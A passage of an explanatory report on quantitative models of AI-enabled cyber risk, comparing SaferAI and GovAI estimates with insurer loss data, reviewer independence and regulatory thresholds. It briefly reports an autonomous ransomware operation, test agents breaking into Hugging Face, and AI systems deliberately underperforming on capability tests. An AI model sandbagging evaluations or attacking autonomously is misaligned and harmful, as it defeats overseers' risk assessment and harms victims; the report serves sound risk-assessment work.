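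Deception's share of losses rose almost fivefold, mainly because other losses fell sharply. The dollar losses from deception rose by only a third and have fallen since late 2024. Incidents at clients' suppliers caused 81.5% of losses in early 2024 and 2.3% two years later.

Fraudulent transfers, the closest match to SaferAI's invoice scenario, rose from 2.9% of losses to 9.2%, but their dollar amount fell slightly, from about $77,000 to $67,000 per 100 policies. Resilience's figures imply that the average claim for such fraud was about $32,000 at the start of the period and $31,000 at the end, although Resilience concludes that each fraud is becoming much more expensive.

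AI may still have helped fraudsters. Large companies are better defended than the small firms and regional banks in SaferAI's scenario, and losses might have fallen further without AI. Recent claims can become more expensive as lawsuits and investigations proceed, so the figures in the last row may rise. An insurer's records also omit losses that its policies don't cover. For example, when an attack took the learning platform Canvas offline in 2026, the outage was too short to trigger cover for lost business, so the disruption to schools and universities doesn't appear as a business-interruption loss.

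Resilience's figure of zero losses from AI-specific attacks also depends on what counts as AI-specific. In one of its cases, the finance chief of a small financial firm joined an online meeting about an urgent acquisition with what sounded like the chief executive and a well-known lawyer. Both voices were AI-generated copies. The finance chief sent the money, and the insurer recovered all of it. If it hadn't, the loss would presumably have been recorded as deception, so the figure could be zero even if AI had helped to cause many losses.

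Losses from unpatched or otherwise vulnerable software, which the ransomware gangs in SaferAI's model use to get in, have fallen more sharply, from about $640,000 per 100 policies in late 2024 to about $50,000 in early 2026. Over the same period, AI became far better at finding and exploiting flaws. Resilience says this year's cases were ordinary failures to install a patch. A few large claims can change this figure a lot, but it shows no sign yet that AI-written exploits are costing these companies money.

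Other measures have changed as one would expect if AI were helping attackers. Resilience cites industry figures showing that the average time between a break-in and the attackers' first move to another machine fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes. Attackers now start exploiting the average flaw seven days before a patch exists. These figures measure speed, which doesn't appear directly in SaferAI's models, and they don't show which attackers used AI.

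Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) also describes a criminal operation called JADEPUFFER, which the security company Sysdig documented in July 2026. The ransomware ran without a human operator from first surveying its target to destroying data, and it fixed one of its own failed steps in 31 seconds. Like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, the operation shows that AI can carry out such attacks, but Resilience gives no figure for the loss.

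### A rough comparison for ransomware

Enough information has been published to attempt a comparison for SaferAI's small-firm ransomware scenario, but not enough for a backtest. Murray and colleagues collected figures from several organisations that track ransomware, including Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, and the security companies Check Point and Sophos. Resilience adds its own claims data and a later Check Point count.

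| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Active ransomware groups | 2023 to 2024 | Up 40% |
| Total ransom payments (Chainalysis) | 2023 to 2024 | Down 36% |
| Ransomware attacks (Check Point) | First quarter of 2025 | Up 126% |
| Average ransom payment (Sophos) | 2024 to 2025 | Down 50% |
| Average recovery cost (Sophos) | 2024 to 2025 | Down 46% |
| Extortion cases (Check Point, cited by Resilience) | Latest year, to 2026 | Up about 30% |
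| Average loss per claim that led to a loss (Resilience) | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Down 40% |

Attacks are becoming more frequent and the typical attack is becoming cheaper for the victim. One can apply the last two rows to SaferAI's baseline and set the result beside the human experts' answers for the most capable AI:

| | Successful attacks per year | Damage per success | Damage per year |
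|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's baseline | 128 | $815,000 | $104 million |
| Baseline adjusted for the latest trends | 166 | $489,000 | $81 million |
| Experts' number of attacks with the most capable AI | 768 | $815,000 | $626 million |

The bottom row uses the experts' figure of 12,000 attacks and leaves the success rate and the damage at their baseline values, so its result is too low if AI raises either of them. Even so, it is almost eight times the result in the middle row. Reported trends to mid-2026 don't look like what the experts described.

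That may be because the conditions the experts described don't exist yet. Their answers assume an AI that can solve the hardest test tasks and criminals who can use all its abilities. The best AI systems for hacking in 2026 came with safeguards, and many gangs probably used older or weaker systems. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the experts' conditional estimate than against the claim that AI has already made ransomware many times worse.

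The middle row's starting point of 128 is an estimate that nobody has checked against a count of such attacks. Its growth rate covers victims of all sizes, and its fall in cost comes from an insurer whose average client has at least 40 times the revenue of the firms in SaferAI's scenario. If small firms' losses grew while large firms' losses fell, the adjustment would go in the wrong direction.

Police action also affects the trend. Law enforcement disrupted LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware operations, in February 2024. Murray and colleagues cite a report that the number of groups listing victims then rose from 43 to 68. The increase could easily be the same criminals regrouping under new names, but someone looking for AI's effect might read it as newcomers.

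Gangs also change their methods. SaferAI's scenario counts only attackers who both steal and encrypt data, but many gangs now skip the encryption. Among Resilience's extortion claims, the share that involved only theft rose from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second. A gang that makes this switch is no longer counted, even though it still extorts firms. The trend then reversed, with attacks that combined both methods rising from 29.4% of Resilience's ransomware figures for 2025 to 46.4% in the first half of 2026. If the same thing happened among small firms, the number of attacks covered by SaferAI's scenario would have grown by more than half in a year, even with no change in the total number of attacks.

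Companies are also keeping more backups that attackers can't alter and refusing more ransom demands, according to Resilience. SaferAI's model holds defences constant, so it could overestimate damage even if it were exactly right about how AI helps attackers.

### Figures that disagree about the past

Backtesting also requires agreement about what happened before AI, and the sources for the ransomware baseline give very different figures. Sophos put the average ransom paid by firms with $10–50 million in revenue at $106,000 in its 2025 survey. Coveware, which handles ransom negotiations, reported a mean of about $550,000 for firms of all sizes in early 2025. LockBit's affiliates collected an average of about $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and 2023, counting victims who didn't pay, and their average payout had dropped to about $5,000 by 2025.

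SaferAI's figure of $550,000 for firms that pay is adjusted from Sophos's $106,000. Murray and colleagues treated the $106,000 as a median and multiplied it by five, because the mean ransom demand in an earlier Sophos survey was about five times the median. If $106,000 was already a mean, the expected ransom per successful attack would be about $32,000, not $165,000. That would reduce the damage per attack by only 16%, because most of that damage is recovery cost, but it would cut a gang's income by four-fifths, which matters for predicting how many newcomers the business will attract.

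Some of the disagreement comes from careless copying. Murray and colleagues list $2.73 million as the average ransom payment in 2024 (from CrowdStrike), the average ransom demand (from IBM) and the average recovery cost (from Sophos). CrowdStrike's payment figure for the year before, $1.82 million, also matches Sophos's recovery cost for that year. This looks like one survey's results repeated by others under the wrong label. Murray and colleagues didn't use the $2.73 million figure in their baseline, but they checked the plausibility of their preferred ransom figure against CrowdStrike's.

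The ambiguity of the word "affiliate" causes a larger problem. LockBit had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims over four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. Similar calculations for other cases give up to six. If an affiliate is a whole gang, SaferAI's baseline of nearly 13 successes per gang per year is two to four times too high. If an affiliate is one person, a ten-person gang would have 33 to 60 successes a year, and the baseline is about three to five times too low. Murray and colleagues treat an affiliate as a gang when they count gangs and as a person when they estimate successes from these records. They gave more weight to their estimate of a gang's working capacity.

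Sources also differ in what they count as an attack. One reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or more than 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people Murray and colleagues think carry out such attacks. They suspect that such sources count every phishing email or automated scan. Their own model counts an attempt only when a gang tries to exploit a flaw it has found, and has about 20 attempts per person each year. Combining a success rate from one kind of source with an attack count from the other could therefore produce an estimate that is wrong by a factor of several thousand.

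Gangs rarely publish their failures, and many victims stay silent to protect their reputation. SaferAI's baseline allows for some of this missing data by using wide ranges, with between 1 and 40 gangs each making between 75 and 500 attacks a year. These ranges reflect real uncertainty, but they would fit so many different histories that the model could hardly fail a backtest, and passing one would be weak evidence that it is accurate.

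### Finding AI's share

Even perfect loss records wouldn't show what AI contributed. The insurer Resilience can see the damage from an attack but not how the attacker wrote the code. Anthropic can see that an account asked for help with malware, but it usually can't see which company the malware hit or what the damage was. Neither company has a routine way to match its records with the other's.

Months can pass between the use of AI and the loss it contributes to. Resilience cites Verizon's finding that 73% of ransomware victims had login details leaked, or were infected with software that steals them, in the year before the attack. An AI-written email might trick an employee into giving up a password in January, the thief might sell it in March, and a gang that never used AI might use it in an attack in May. The insurer would record an ordinary ransomware attack, and an investigator who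 asked the gang about its tools would not learn that AI was involved.

Verizon included some of Anthropic's results in its annual data breach report, so the two kinds of evidence at least appear together. The misuse database that Aguirre and colleagues propose would go further if it also recorded losses, but it would still miss attackers who run AI on their own computers, where developers cannot monitor them.

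The remaining problem is estimating what would have happened without AI. SaferAI deliberately built its baseline from older statistics, covering roughly the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. At that time, even the best AI models had little hacking ability. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench. The baseline is therefore a fair picture of ransomware without AI in about 2023, but the comparison should use an estimate for 2026, after the police operation against LockBit, better backups and the shift to data theft.

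Even if the $81 million in the rough comparison were exact, loss records couldn't show how AI changed the damage, because they don't show what the damage would have been without it. Compared with SaferAI's $104 million, the figure suggests that AI had no effect or even helped defenders. But if better backups and police work would have cut the damage to $54 million without AI, then AI raised it by half. If the damage would have fallen only to $90 million, AI reduced it by a tenth. As more gangs use AI for routine work, there will be fewer attacks without AI from which to estimate what the damage would have been.

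## How reviewers and governments have judged the estimates

Loss records can't yet show whether the models are accurate, so a government or company that wants to use one has to rely on the judgment of informed people. Reviewers have examined several models, but many of these reviewers build similar models themselves. Lawmakers and regulators have begun to ask for the kind of assessment the modelers offer, but they haven't chosen a method or endorsed an estimate.

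### Who reviewed the models

GovAI puts its reports through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers don't know one another's names. Righetti notes this at the front of his epidemic report, and Halstead and Righetti state that their worm report was also peer reviewed. Neither statement describes the reviewers' objections. The survey in which outside experts gave their own values for Righetti's parameters is more informative, because readers can see how far those values differ from his.

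SaferAI named its reviewers. Murray and colleagues thank 20 advisers and reviewers in their methodology paper, and Murray and colleagues thank four in the cyber report. Both papers add that giving advice doesn't imply endorsement. With the names, anyone can check how independent the reviewers were. Five of the 20 (Clay, Hayrapet, Heiding, Nevo and Swanda) went on to co-write the cyber report that applied the method. Several others had written competing or related work:

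| Person | Advised on or reviewed | Also co-wrote or wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead | Both SaferAI papers | GovAI's worm report |
| Righetti | SaferAI's methodology paper | GovAI's epidemic and worm reports, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel report and the Active Site laboratory trial |
| Lukošiūtė | SaferAI's methodology paper and the workshop paper | A critique of AI cyber tests with Swanda, and an estimate of global cybercrime losses with Halstead and Righetti |
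| Wisakanto | SaferAI's methodology paper | The workshop paper |
| Gimenez | SaferAI's cyber report | An earlier SaferAI study that converted benchmark scores into risk estimates |

Twelve of the 20 advisers did not co-author SaferAI's cyber report, GovAI's epidemic and worm reports or the workshop paper. Some overlap between advisers and authors is hard to avoid in a field this small.

Reviewers' connections to the modelers probably affect which mistakes they find. Someone who builds such models is well placed to notice a wrong number or a missing step, but has less reason to ask whether multiplying expert estimates is a good idea at all. Fabien Roger raised that question in public comments after SaferAI had published. He had co-written an earlier SaferAI paper on risk management for frontier AI, so a connection to the modelers doesn't rule out criticism. Connections matter more when counting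 how many researchers support a method. If GovAI and SaferAI researchers both favour the same four-part calculation, their support shouldn't be counted as two separate endorsements.

The workshop paper compares the SaferAI and Berkeley methods side by side and is the closest thing to a joint review of them. But Murray of SaferAI and Jackson and Raman of the Berkeley group wrote the first draft, so the comparison came from people who had built the methods. Four of the 11 authors work at SaferAI, and two of the five named reviewers, Lukošiūtė and Mallah, had advised on SaferAI's methodology paper.

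Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop's participants wanted stricter review of risk models that governments would rely on. The participants thought an organisation shouldn't provide services to an AI developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk models, and outside evaluators to challenge or extend them using their own information. Jackson and colleagues also list the random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research, since a developer that can choose its evaluator can choose a lenient one. No published misuse model appears to have been reviewed by an independent team that used its own data to look for errors.

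### What laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls on the developers of the most advanced systems to model and estimate "systemic" risks. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Murray and colleagues designed their methodology with the Code's four kinds of systemic risk in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

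Jackson and colleagues say that nobody agrees on what the state of the art is. One developer could therefore submit numerical models, another could submit a written account of possible attack routes, and both could claim to have met the standard. To reject the written account, a regulator would have to point to a better existing method. The published models are among the few candidates, although their authors call them first attempts.

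California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI developers to deal with catastrophic risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises both laws as covering risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures set how bad an event must be, but not how likely. Regulators in older industries set both. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark, for example, is that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

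The definition sets no probability threshold, so it is hard to apply to the published estimates. Righetti's epidemic would kill far more than 50 people, so it is severe enough to count whether its yearly chance is 0.15% or 1.0%. But a developer can't use these figures to decide whether AI that raises the chance from 0.15% to 1.0% contributes "materially" unless someone has said how large a contribution is material.

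The definition also excludes some of the harm that the models estimate. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, not a year's total. In SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against small firms, each successful attack costs about $815,000. Even if AI caused ten thousand more of these attacks a year, costing more than $8 billion in total, no single attack would come near the law's $1 billion threshold. GovAI's worm and power grid reports fit the law better because they are about single, very destructive attacks.

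No government body appears to have adopted, rejected or formally reviewed any of the published estimates. SaferAI says it has begun partnering with AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations learn to model risk themselves. This suggests that officials are interested in the method, but not that they accept SaferAI's numbers. In nuclear power, by contrast, the US regulator commissioned its own reactor study and then appointed a group to criticise it.

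Simulated experts may be another obstacle to official use. Workshop participants expected policymakers to be more sceptical of estimates from language models than of estimates from people, even if the models forecast as well. Eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios rely on simulated experts.

Some participants suggested an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together results from many independent models. They also noted that the panel works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. Jackson and colleagues write that the panel has tended to understate how fast the climate would change. An AI panel would face similar pressure from companies and states with a large stake in its findings.

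### What AI developers use instead

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the industry body's member firms decide when to add safeguards. Risk thresholds, which limit likelihood or severity, measure risk directly, but the Forum considers them "difficult to implement reliably" because future risks are complex and uncertain. Capability thresholds, which depend on what a system can do, are easier to measure and have become the most common kind.

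Here are four of the conditions, the first three quoted by the Forum and the last by Anterola and colleagues:

| Developer | What triggers more safeguards | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AI gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift" in finding valuable new software flaws and automating attacks on them | How much uplift is material |
| Google DeepMind | AI helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm is severe |
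| Meta (one of three) | Scaled-up fraud and scams cause widespread economic damage | How much damage is widespread |
| OpenAI ("High") | AI removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Which targets count as reasonably hardened |

None of the four contains a probability or a dollar figure. The Forum accepts that words such as "significant" leave developers to use their own judgement and make firms hard to compare. Its open questions include how a system's performance on tests translates into risk, which SaferAI's models are meant to estimate.

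Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk model. The Forum classes it as a capability threshold, while Anterola and colleagues class it as one based on outcomes. Read literally, the wording requires someone to estimate expected harm with and without the AI, if only roughly and informally. The Forum's table also includes Anthropic's wording about sophisticated destructive attacks, but Anterola and colleagues report that the policy it came from left the exact threshold undecided. They add that the February 2026 version dropped cyberattacks from its thresholds, although Anthropic still tests for cyberattack ability.

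The Forum does recommend part of what the risk modelers do. It advises firms to describe who might attack, by what steps and with what impact, and to look for the bottlenecks that AI could remove. Its recommended process does not include estimating how likely each scenario is. So developers and modelers largely agree on how to think about an attack, but disagree about whether anyone can usefully estimate its probability.

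### A proposal to translate the thresholds

Anterola and colleagues think vague and differing thresholds encourage a race to the bottom, since a company with strict safeguards falls behind one that interprets its own policy loosely. They propose a common minimum standard, stated as expected yearly harm, that outsiders could audit. They use SaferAI's method to work towards it, and they add up the extra harm that AI would cause through each type of attack.

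They then adjust for how a developer releases its system. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI would add $10 billion a year in damage if anyone could use it through the developer's servers. The damage might fall to $1 billion if only vetted users had access, or rise to $20 billion if anyone could download the system and strip out its safeguards. With a limit of $5 billion, the developer could release the system to vetted users but not to the public. A threshold based only on capability would give the same result for all three releases.

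For the baseline, Anterola and colleagues use the estimate by Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024. The choice matters a great deal if AI raises damage by a given percentage:

| Baseline | Damage added by a 10% rise |
|---|---|
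| FBI's reported losses | $1.7 billion |
| Bottom of the interval | $10 billion |
| Central estimate | $50 billion |
| Top of the interval | $100 billion |

Anterola and colleagues treat the $500 billion as a guide to the order of magnitude and the FBI's figure as a lower bound, because many victims never report their losses. They also warn that the $500 billion includes spending on defence, so it can't be compared directly with the $1 billion in SB 53.

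All their values for attack volumes, success rates and release conditions are their own, offered "for illustration", and they write that the calculation does not determine whether a developer should release a system. They consider the evidence weakest for the release adjustments, which could change the result more than any other single input. They give no number for biological weapons because they think the evidence is too thin to defend one. Righetti had much the same evidence and published a number, though a very uncertain one. They differ partly because a figure that companies must comply with has to survive a legal or technical challenge, whereas Righetti wanted to show what a given test result would imply.

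### Warnings and proposed uses

The modelers give similar warnings about their own results. GovAI describes Halstead and Righetti's worm model as an initial step, and Righetti's own model as a simple model of a threat that experts disagree about. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers "at this time", but think the results are useful for "relative and directional analysis", such as ranking risks.

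The cyber report offers its method in the hope that it will help companies decide whether to release a system and help regulators set limits on expected harm. The methodology paper argues that giving ranges and running simulations makes it possible to make claims about total risk with high confidence, such as being 90% sure that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion once a system passes some benchmark score.

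Murray and colleagues probably mean the uses as goals for a mature method and the warnings as a description of today's results. But the simulation can't justify high confidence in a total, because it only passes on the uncertainty the experts expressed. If the experts' ranges are too narrow, as the language models' were on Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark questions, the 90% figure will be too high however many random values the computer draws.

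The recommended use, comparing risks, needs some care too, because the simulated experts may underestimate quantities by different amounts in different scenarios.

Setting thresholds places even greater demands on the estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest starting from a limit on overall risk and working out what share of it to give one scenario. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add $10 billion a year in cyber damage, and a modeler judges that one type of ransomware represents 2% of the problem, or $200 million. If the model predicts $500 million in damage without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent 60% of it, and the developer has to show that they do. If the right share was 1%, they must prevent 80%. The regulator would be enforcing a judgement about how representative the scenario is, which no expert panel has yet made. According to Jackson and colleagues, enforcing thresholds may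 also require cautious assumptions and upper bounds, which models that leave out many types of attack can't provide.

### Uncertain numbers and unstated ones

The main argument for publishing uncertain numbers is that a decision to release an AI system implies a view of the risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. Without published numbers, two developers could both report that their systems give attackers no "significant" help, and neither they nor a regulator would find out that one had in mind $50 million of extra damage a year and the other $5 billion. Written numbers can also be tested. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials of AI-assisted hacking, and they say one of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can do everything in BountyBench, attacks per gang will rise enough for security companies to notice.

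SaferAI adds that companies can easily revise a threshold stated in words when it becomes inconvenient. A company could also revise a numerical threshold, but outsiders would notice the change more easily.

Workshop participants, however, warned that adding detail to a model may create "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor, because the result then depends on many weakly supported assumptions. They preferred to combine several rough sources of evidence and aim for the right order of magnitude. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports similar doubts among experts on AI and biology, who said that variable data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to measure uplift rigorously or set a credible baseline. Many of them were still confident that people can meaningfully reduce the risk today, so they didn't think a precise estimate was needed before acting.

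The published ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. SaferAI's totals assume that benchmark scores show what an AI system can do, but testers may fail to draw out its full ability, or the system may deliberately perform badly. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if a risk model included it explicitly, because a misleadingly low score makes the estimates too low in every scenario at once.

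Wisakanto and colleagues report risk in bands that each span roughly an order of magnitude, which avoids suggesting that anyone knows the chance of an epidemic to two digits. But if one band ran from 0.1% to 1%, the risk could rise sixfold, from 0.15% to 0.9%, and stay in the same band. Where the increase is better supported than the level, as several of the expert surveys suggest, bands discard the more useful part of the estimate.

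An uncertain estimate can help with some decisions and not others. Halstead and Righetti estimate that AI able to write elite exploits would add $1–10 billion a year in damage from worms. A safeguard that prevented a tenth of that damage would save $100 million to $1 billion a year. By that estimate, it would be worth buying at $50 million a year but not at $2 billion, and at $500 million the answer would be unclear. A government that knew only that the added risk was "substantial" couldn't tell these cases apart.

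The conclusion is only as good as the range, though, and other figures from the same report give different ones:

| Basis | Added damage per year | Saved by preventing a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Step model | $1–10 billion | $100 million–1 billion |
| Step model, if the extra risk lasts three months | $0.25–2.5 billion | $25–250 million |
| Median answers to the direct question | $23–52 billion | $2.3–5.2 billion |

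In the second row the $50 million safeguard may not pay for itself, and in the third even the $2 billion one does. An official who saw only the first row would feel surer of both answers than the evidence allows. Publishing that row alone is the false precision that critics worry about. With all three, the official can see that the $50 million safeguard is a good buy on most assumptions, and that the case for the $2 billion one depends on survey answers that Halstead and Righetti themselves doubt.
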